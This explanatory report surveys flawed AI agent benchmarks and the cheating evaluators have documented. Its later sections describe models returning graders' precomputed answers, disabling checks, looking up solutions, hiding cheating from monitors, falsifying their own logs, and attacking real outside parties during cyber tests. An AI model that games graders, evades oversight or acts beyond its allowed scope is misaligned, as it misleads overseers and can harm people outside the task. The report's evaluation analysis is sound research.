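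In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, which was supposed to be a better benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then had reviewed twice. In one review, agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, labelling 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

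Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests that cover too little to catch an incomplete repair. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another problem, tests that require a bug. An operator in the software flipt should return true when a value is *not* on a list, but its programmers accidentally made it do the opposite. The benchmark uses the tests from before they noticed the mistake. For the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, the right answer is true, but the test expects false, so an agent that implements the operator correctly will fail.

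Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro nevertheless rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 tasks in every 100 are broken, only 70 are sound. Even a model that passes all 70 needs at least 10 passes on broken tasks to reach 80.3 percent. In general, when $P$ percent of tasks pass and $B$ percent are broken, the overlap is at least

$$P + B - 100$$

which gives 7.7 percent with the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 percent with the engineers'. Thin tests could account for some of these passes, since they let incomplete repairs through. But the engineers chose thin tests as the most common problem for only 9.4 percent of the benchmark. On their figures, then, at least 5 tasks in 100 had some other main fault and still produced a pass. The models may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or they may have seen the original repair. The score doesn't distinguish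 between these explanations.

A repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro may help. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on tests that require more than the task description states, already cites a follow-up called SWE-Bench Pro Verified.

### Checks that accept incomplete work

A few false passes on software tasks can change a leaderboard, because leading agents often have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that incorrect patches had passed in 5.2 percent of tasks. Correcting the verdicts changed 24 percent of the top 50 positions. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by ddkang that accompanies the checklist, reports that better tests affected the ranking of 41 percent of agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks from the same source.

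The company Datacurve has criticized SWE-bench Pro and published a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. OpenAI's audit found a broadly similar share, but of broken tasks rather than wrong verdicts, and Datacurve had an interest in the result.

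Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes from the correct patch for each of 106 DeepSWE tasks and ran the official checks. In 36 tasks, the incomplete patch got full marks. They also found that 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept a corrupted output that reviewers judged defective. A grader for a genetics task measured precision using only the genes that belonged in the answer, so adding wrong genes did not lower an agent's score.

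Zhang and colleagues counted a fault only after running a wrong solution through the real grader and seeing it pass. Their counts are therefore solid evidence that the faults exist. But the auditors constructed the wrong solutions on purpose, so the counts don't measure how often agents' own work passes because of these faults.

### Faults in half of the airline tasks

The airline tasks have problems beyond impossible requests. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They used these patterns to help write the rubric for their two judging models, then checked every task by hand.

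They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking that the policy said it could not cancel.
- In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous. One simulated customer didn't want to "waste" a certificate, but nothing explained what would count as wasting it.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was wrong. A tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

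Kirgis and colleagues measured each model by pass^5, which requires success in all five runs. The average across the models was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones. Since each half counts equally, the average on the faulty tasks, $x$, follows from

$$\frac{40.0 + x}{2} = 20.8$$

which gives 1.6 percent. The original score was close to half the score on the sound tasks because the other half of the benchmark contributed almost nothing.

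Dropping tasks that agents fail raises the average score even if the tasks are merely hard, so the result depends on whether the faults are real. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same benchmark and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks. Of the judging models, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including many that the human reviewers considered sound.

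The corrected score may still be too high, because the judging models reviewed only failed runs. The correction therefore removes false failures but not false passes, such as a run in which the agent passes by doing nothing.

### Wrongly failed runs on websites and desktops

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) also started with failed runs. In July 2026 they sampled published runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and analysed 150 that had officially failed. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

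The audit found that 15.3 percent of the failure verdicts were wrong (95 percent confidence interval, 10.4 to 22.0 percent). In 10.7 percent of all failure verdicts, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work, and in 4.7 percent the task was broken. Another 3.3 percent remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Task done but failed | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
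| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The errors reflect how each benchmark works. WebArena compares answers with a reference, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five recommendations for single books. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, from another. One OSWorld task involves the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data. WorkArena checks specific records in business software and wrongly failed none of the 24 runs in the sample, but with so few runs, the true rate of wrong failures could be as high as about 14 percent.

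Dong and colleagues did not audit passes, so their results don't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Suppose an agent scores 40 percent on such a benchmark and completed 10.7 percent of the tasks it was marked as failing. That adds 6.4 completed tasks per 100. Its true success rate is 46.4 percent if all of its passes are right, but below 40 percent if more than about 16 percent of them are false.

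False failures are easier to find than false passes because developers investigate when an agent fails an easy task, but rarely recheck a pass. The team reviving old software found 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 caused false failures and only 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the team had initially blamed the model. It caught some of these defects by comparing several independently generated programs. If the programs agree with each other but not with the expected answer, the expected answer is worth checking.

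Drawing tasks at random avoids this bias towards failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agents' failures, reports its developers' review of 20 randomly chosen environments. Six were faulty. One had a wrong expected value, and the other five had an unclear output format. Some checks required an exact byte-for-byte match, including the order of fields, which the instructions had not specified. Because the sample is small, the true share of faulty environments could be anywhere from about 15 to 52 percent. A separate classification of 940 failures attributed only 3.1 percent to the harness, so a benchmark can contain many imperfect tasks while most of the failures it records are still fair.

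### A loophole that helped the customer

People sometimes still disagree with a grade after reading the log. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so the grader counts a refusal as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 found ways around the rule, and Anthropic describes two of them in the model's system card, the technical report published with its release. In some runs the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted. In others it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for higher cabins. Sometimes it then moved the customer back down. The customer got the new flights and each step was within the wording of the policy, but the grader marked these runs as failures.

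Anthropic's launch announcement called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The system card is more guarded and acknowledges a gap between following the letter of an instruction and following its spirit.

The imaginary airline's policy has a similar loophole. Ms Okafor's Friday flight is non-refundable, but a customer who cancels within 24 hours of purchase gets a full refund. If moving her to another fare counts as a new purchase, an agent could change her fare, cancel an hour later and refund everything. She would be happy and the agent would have followed all four rules, but the airline would lose $210 that its policy was supposed to protect, and much more if the agent did the same for everyone.

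This is also a problem for the formula, because defining $p$ requires a definite answer to whether the agent did the task. The verdict is a false failure if the task is to help the customer within the written rules, but it is right if the task is to carry out what the airline intended. The policy doesn't specify which the agent should aim for.

There is a good case for the stricter reading, since an employee who upgraded passengers, changed their flights and downgraded them again would know that the airline wanted to prevent this. But the failure is weak evidence that the model can't follow a policy. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change, which suggests that the model was responding to the policy's wording.

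Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, covering these loopholes and several other faults, and sent the corrections to the benchmark's developers. It reported both sets of scores:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are nearly tied, and Opus 4.1 is seven points behind. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 leads by about ten points, and Opus 4.1 is slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, so independent confirmation would be useful. Its advice did not favour its new model, though, because Anthropic recommended against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how reliably they follow a policy.

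## Passing the check without doing the task

A faulty repair that passes an incomplete test usually does so by accident. An agent can also pass by finding a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the work the evaluator intended. Researchers often call this reward hacking and evaluators tend to call it cheating, though neither term has to imply an intention to deceive. Shortcuts are harder to correct for than accidental errors because a more capable agent can find more of them.

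### How a shortcut arises

A grader checks a proxy for the task, something easier to inspect than the result people want. For Ms Okafor's refund, the proxy is a row in the refunds table. Suppose the airline's software has a second tool, which clerks use to record refunds they have already paid in cash. It writes the same row but sends no payment. An agent could remove the Sunday flight from her booking, call this tool and leave the database exactly as the goal state requires. It would pass the check, but outside a test Ms Okafor would not receive her refund.

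This agent has ended in a state that the grader accepts even though the task isn't done. It may have done so without planning to cheat. If the payment tool returns an error, an agent that keeps trying tools until the record looks right may eventually use the one for cash refunds.

Training can turn such a discovery into a habit. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more probable when they lead to a reward, and on many tasks the reward is a grader's verdict. Suppose that on some hard tasks an honest attempt passes 20 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 90 percent of the time. If $q_n$ is the share of attempts that use the shortcut after $n$ rounds of training, a simplified model of the process is

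$$\frac{q_{n+1}}{1-q_{n+1}} = \frac{q_n}{1-q_n} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2}$$

A model that initially takes the shortcut in 5 percent of attempts takes it in 19 percent after one round of training, 52 percent after two and 83 percent after three. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also reinforce any attempt that passes the check. The shortcut has little advantage when honest attempts nearly always pass, but when the task is impossible, only a shortcut can earn a reward.

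A model gets no reward during an evaluation, so METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats cheating there as evidence of what the model learned in training, presumably in similar environments.

### Lookups, weak tests and interference

An agent can look up the answer, exploit a weak test or interfere with the grader. Evaluators need a different remedy for each.

A looked-up answer is usually correct, so a stricter check of the end state won't catch it. The evaluator has to block access to the answer or read the log. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found OpenAI's o3 looking up answers on SWE-bench Verified. Because the bugs in that benchmark are old, the model could download a later version of the software and read the fix, which wouldn't be possible with a new bug.

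An agent exploits a weak test when it submits work that passes but doesn't solve the problem. In one of CAISI's examples, a bug made a program's safety check fail. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug, a shortcut that better tests would catch.

An agent interferes with grading when it changes the program that produces the verdict or the information that program uses. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, the model instead submitted code that found and returned the correct answer the grader had already computed, and stopped the grader from timing the work properly. Better tests help little if the agent can alter them, so the grader has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. CAISI saw several models edit SWE-bench's test files, but the edits didn't affect the verdict because the harness restores the original files before grading.

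Hamin and Edelman, who introduce CAISI's findings, use "grader gaming" for both exploiting weak tests and interfering with the grader, and "solution contamination" for looking up answers. Kirgis and colleagues treat interference as a separate category. This is useful because an agent that tampers with a grader can pass any task, while a weak test usually helps it with only one.

### What evaluators found in 2025

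METR's examples came from its tests of models that could write software and do AI research. It detected reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it detected reward hacking in about 30 percent of o3's runs, including every run on one task. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different.

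Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, METR also tried adding different instructions to the prompt, such as a request not to cheat, and ran o3 20 times with each. o3 still planned to cheat in most of the runs with each instruction. METR knows of only one case of similar behaviour among its human testers, who had a financial incentive to score well, although they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

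CAISI later searched its old evaluation logs with a language model and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. Agents had passed by cheating in 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles where the agent must find a secret string. On SWE-bench Verified, lookups accounted for 0.1 percent of logs and weak tests for 0.2 percent. The highest figure was 4.8 percent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents overloaded a server until it stopped responding instead of exploiting a particular vulnerability as the task required.

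These percentages are lower bounds, and they average over models that behaved very differently. All five weak-test cases on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini and make up 1 percent of that model's 498 tasks. CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, but none guessed correctly.

### What the harnesses allow

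A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to test how high it could score on eight well-known benchmarks solely by exploiting their harnesses. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100 percent on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100 percent on a sixth, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld.

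The team blames poor isolation between the agent and the grader more than individual bugs in the scoring code. SWE-bench Verified's harness, for example, protects the test files, but the Berkeley agent got its 100 percent by making every test report a pass, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cyber evaluations. A follow-up paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), presents a tool that searches for such flaws automatically. The tool found working exploits in all ten benchmarks it examined and reached near-perfect scores on nine.

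The Berkeley researchers designed their agent to cheat, so their test doesn't show how often ordinary agents cheat. CAISI's models were trying to solve tasks, and they cheated successfully in at most a few percent of logs. But the Berkeley test does show that an agent can get a high score on the benchmarks it covered without doing the work, so evidence that an agent did the work has to come from its log or from the design of the harness.

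### How often current models take shortcuts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search for cheating in its cyber evaluations of five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through any action that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. All five models attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* cites AISI's chart, in which the rate of attempts ranges from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated the results it publishes.

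*CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants opportunities to cheat in tasks from ten categories, including mathematics, coding and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Google's Gemini and for DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok.

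*Every Model Cheats* cites an April 2026 audit of Cybench by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who found that 16 of 464 successful runs had passed through published solutions or overwritten tests. That is more than ten times CAISI's rate for the same benchmark, but CAISI divided by all its logs and the later audit only by the successful ones. The figures in this field often differ because they count different things:

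| Tasks | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 2025 logs | Passes by cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Cybench, 2026 audit | Passes by cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| UK cyber evaluations | Attempts to cheat | All runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Tasks with planted opportunities | Cheating | Average over ten categories | 11–78% |

Measuring how far cheating inflates a benchmark score requires the rate of successful cheating. The rate of attempts is more informative about the model's tendencies, since a well-built harness can stop attempts from succeeding. Planted opportunities give models the same chances to cheat, which makes them easier to compare, but they don't show how often such opportunities come up in real work. A low rate doesn't prove that an agent is honest. *CheatBench* warns that it shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities the benchmark's developers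 had planned.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *Background* describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible, so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend among its five models and attributes much of the difference between them to training. It could easily have missed a trend with so few models, all of them recent and strong, but its explanation would fit the large differences between developers in *CheatBench*.

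All of these measurements are limited by the difficulty of detecting cheating. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, and in 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning contained no sign of the violation. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If detected cheating falls, evaluators will have to work out whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

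### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating had its largest known effect on a published measurement in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another task, it obtained hidden code that described the expected answer.

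METR calculated the horizon under three rules for these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model, the tasks and the runs are the same. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, with 2 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 4 runs in which it cheats its way to a pass. Its success rate is

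$$\frac{2}{10} = 20\% \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{6} \approx 33\% \qquad\qquad \frac{2+4}{10} = 60\%$$

if METR counts the cheating as failure, leaves it out or counts it as success. Only the last rate is above one half. If the agent does this on most long tasks, counting the cheating as success moves the 50 percent point beyond them, to lengths where there are few tasks or none.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This matches what a client would get, since the agent did not do the work within the rules. But it probably understates what the model can do, because some of those runs might have succeeded without cheating if the model had not found a shortcut first.

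Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated avoids guessing how they would have gone otherwise, and would work well if cheating happened at random. But if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks, the remaining runs are unrepresentative, and if it cheats in every run of a task, no data remains for that task. METR lost all its data on several long tasks this way, and these were among the most informative for the estimate. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

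Counting cheating as success is the natural choice for someone who wants a cautious upper limit on what the model might be able to do. The model did reach a passing state, sometimes with considerable skill, and reviewers can disagree about whether an unusual method is cheating. In the example, if the agent had not cheated in the four runs where it did, its success rate would have been between 20 percent, the score when cheating counts as failure, and 60 percent, the score when it counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, though, the upper estimate is far beyond the task lengths at which METR considers its tasks reliable.

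METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The confidence intervals don't capture all the uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its rule were right and METR had identified the cheating correctly. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have changed all three horizons.

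METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which could have problems of their own. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

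In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent retrieves a flag to prove that it has exploited a software vulnerability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Early accounts treated it as an attempt to steal answers, and The Decoder still described it that way when it covered AISI's results. But within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal it. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify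 any flag they had not obtained through the intended vulnerability.

As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented the check on transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check, partly by altering their own logs. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents told that someone will examine how they reached a result may therefore replace a crude shortcut with a more elaborate one.

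Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers had unknowingly included some vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit. AISI describes a similar case, in which it accidentally misconfigured a task so that no honest solution existed. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Broken tasks usually lower scores, and in both of these cases they also gave a persistent agent a reason to attack the systems around the test.

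METR's explanation is plausible but not certain. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from the data. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and they included an internal model known for its persistence. The incident therefore shows what such agents can do together, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

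### Is a win a win?

The objection that only outcomes matter is most persuasive when the agent takes a shortcut that people also use at work. A programmer who finds a fix online has done her job, so an evaluation that fails an agent for doing the same could underestimate the agent.

Testing an agent with full internet access is fine if people will use it that way. CAISI accordingly defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model may have understood about the rules. A shortcut becomes a problem when it depends on something that exists only in the test. For example, an agent can look up a published walkthrough for a puzzle from an old competition, but it won't find one for a client's network.

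Suppose an agent passes a share $h$ of its tests honestly and a share $c$ by shortcuts, and would still succeed in a fraction $r$ of the shortcut cases in real use, either because the shortcut is available there or because the agent can also do the work. Its expected success rate on otherwise similar tasks is

$$h + rc$$

If an agent scores 80 percent, with 60 points earned without shortcuts and 20 through them, its real success rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, depending on how many of the shortcut tasks it could have solved properly. If it could have solved fewer than a quarter of them, an agent that scores 65 percent without shortcuts is better in practice, despite scoring 15 points lower. CAISI similarly objects that loopholes unfairly penalize models that keep to the intent of their instructions.

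Evaluators can estimate how much a shortcut raised scores by removing it and testing again. An agent that can do the task another way still passes. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, and CAISI reports that performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale blocked access to the site. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that repairs to CVE-Bench also lowered agents' success rates.

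Some shortcuts do work outside the test, and this can be worse. Attackers can overload real servers, so the agents that did this on CVE-Bench showed a usable ability, but not the one the benchmark was meant to measure. Shortcuts can also fool a business's own checks. If the airline's managers monitor the refund desk by counting rows in the refunds table, an agent that only records a cash refund will fool them as it fooled the grader. They would probably find out when Ms Okafor told them that no money had reached her card.

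## Harm and rule-breaking that the check does not look at

An agent that only records a cash refund has not done its task, because Ms Okafor never gets her money. But an agent can also complete the task and still break the airline's rules. For example, it might find her booking from the email address on her message without asking for her reference and surname, as the first rule in the policy requires. If it then handles the rest of the conversation correctly, cancelling the Sunday flight, refunding $180 to her card and leaving the Friday flight unchanged, the grader returns a 1. Some researchers call a run like this a "corrupt success".

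### What the grader leaves free

Suppose $n$ variables describe the end state, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and the grader checks only those in a set $G$. The verdict is then

$$v = g(x_G)$$

Two end states that agree on every variable in $G$ get the same verdict, so changes to anything else, called side effects, don't affect the agent's score. The airline's grader compares the whole database, which makes $G$ large, but $G$ still excludes emails the agent sends and files it creates elsewhere.

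Skipping an identity check or a confirmation does not change the end state, so even a grader that checked every variable in that state would miss it.

Skipping the identity check also does no harm in the test, because every simulated customer is who they claim to be. Asking for a surname never changes the result and only makes the conversation longer. With real customers, a stranger could write in Ms Okafor's name and, without the check, find out when she will be away and cancel her flights.

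The airline could test whether agents follow the rule by adding impostors to its simulated customers. If 5 in every 100 customers gave the wrong surname, and the goal state for those tasks was an unchanged booking, an agent that cancelled flights without checking the surname would fail them. These tests would catch only violations of rules that the developers thought to test, and only when the harm shows up in the database. An agent that refused the cancellation but told the impostor the date of the flight would still pass.

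### An old problem in a new setting

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, illustrates the problem of side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot's objective covers only the position of the box, knocking over the vase carries no penalty. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room contains too many things to list them all.

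They discussed a more general solution, which is to penalize the robot for its overall impact on its surroundings. In a simple version, the robot maximizes

$$R' = R - \lambda\, d(s, s_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the state $s$ is from a baseline $s_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The baseline is difficult to choose. If $s_0$ is the state before the agent started, the penalty also counts changes that other people make, so an airline agent could reduce its penalty by stopping other customers from booking. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

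Measuring distance is difficult too, because a simple count of changes treats adding a note to a booking and deleting the booking as equally serious. Later researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Alexander Turner, proposed penalties based on how much an action reduces what the agent can still achieve. Under such a penalty, a robot loses more for breaking a vase than for moving it, because it can put a moved vase back.

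Comparing the whole database with a goal state works like a very strict impact penalty, since any unexpected difference fails the run. This protects well against side effects inside the database. But neither the comparison nor an impact penalty would catch an agent that skips the identity check before a refund, because its only impact is the refund it was supposed to make.

### Passing runs that broke a rule

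*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) looked for rule-breaking in 424 customer service runs from τ²-bench. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and then check the log against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 contained at least one procedural violation.

In one of these runs, a customer named Sophia had seven flight reservations and suspected that she had booked some by mistake. The agent found the conflicts, asked which bookings she wanted to drop and cancelled the two she chose. AgentPex also marked the final state as correct, but it found that the agent had broken its instructions four times by sending the customer text in the same message as a tool call. The agent also remarked that her itinerary "now makes more sense", despite a rule against subjective comments, and it didn't look up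 the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. The second lookup was a step in a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, so the airline's policy may not have required it.

Few customers would object to any of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, released in 2024, so the 83 percent figure is weak evidence about current agents. Its most common violation was the one in Sophia's run, putting text and a tool call in one message. This accounted for 449 of the 723 violations recorded for the model and is usually harmless. In 11 other cases the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator tool, and in the published example its sum was correct.

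The other two models broke different rules:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 140 | 144 | 140 |
| Runs passed | 41.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Text and a tool call in one message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Required identity check skipped | 0 | 0 | 7 |

o4-mini had the best score for following the required workflow, yet it was the only model that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity. A company would probably prefer hundreds of badly formatted messages to seven unverified account changes. The pass rates give no hint of this difference, although their similarity is partly a result of how Sharma and colleagues selected the runs, since they aimed for a success rate of about 35 percent.

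AgentPex relies on a model's judgement, so some of its findings could be wrong. People who reviewed 13 reported violations of rules about the agent's messages agreed with every one, but all 13 came from the telephone support tasks. The study also covers only one benchmark.

Some violations can be confirmed without judgement, by checking the log for a missing tool call. *Human-on-the-Bridge* describes agents that claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool, and agents that silently skipped mandatory compliance calls. The paper's author works for the company behind the test software, so independent results on how common these failures are would be useful, but the affiliation gives little reason to doubt that they happen.

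One response is to count a success only if the agent also kept the rules. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use business websites, does this with a measure called completion under policy. Kirgis and colleagues cite its finding that web agents broke written policies on when to involve the user. If $b_j$ is 1 when the agent breaks rule $j$ and 0 otherwise, the stricter verdict is

$$v_{\text{policy}} = v \prod_j (1 - b_j)$$

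If this rule were applied to every violation that AgentPex reported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have 10 successes in 140 runs, and its score would fall from 41 to 7 percent. The lower score would be a poor guide to whether the agent is safe to use, because a remark about an itinerary would count as much as a skipped identity check. The measure is useful only if someone first decides which rules are important enough that breaking them should fail a run.

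### Actions against people outside the test

An agent with internet access can affect people whom the evaluators never considered. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

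A score based on whether the agent solves the challenge would not reveal any of this. AISI found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Impossible tasks may push agents towards breaking rules, but they don't fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

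Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

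AISI also couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. This was even less certain in four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cyber evaluations. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks a real company while believing it is simulated has made a different mistake from one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway. The harm to the company is the same, and a grader that checks only whether the agent solved the challenge detects neither mistake.

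AISI then tested for this behaviour in simulated environments, where no real person could be harmed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes agents trying to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges, again with the classifiers off. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on, and nobody had asked the agents to carry one out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tasks, so its result is weaker evidence than the other two.

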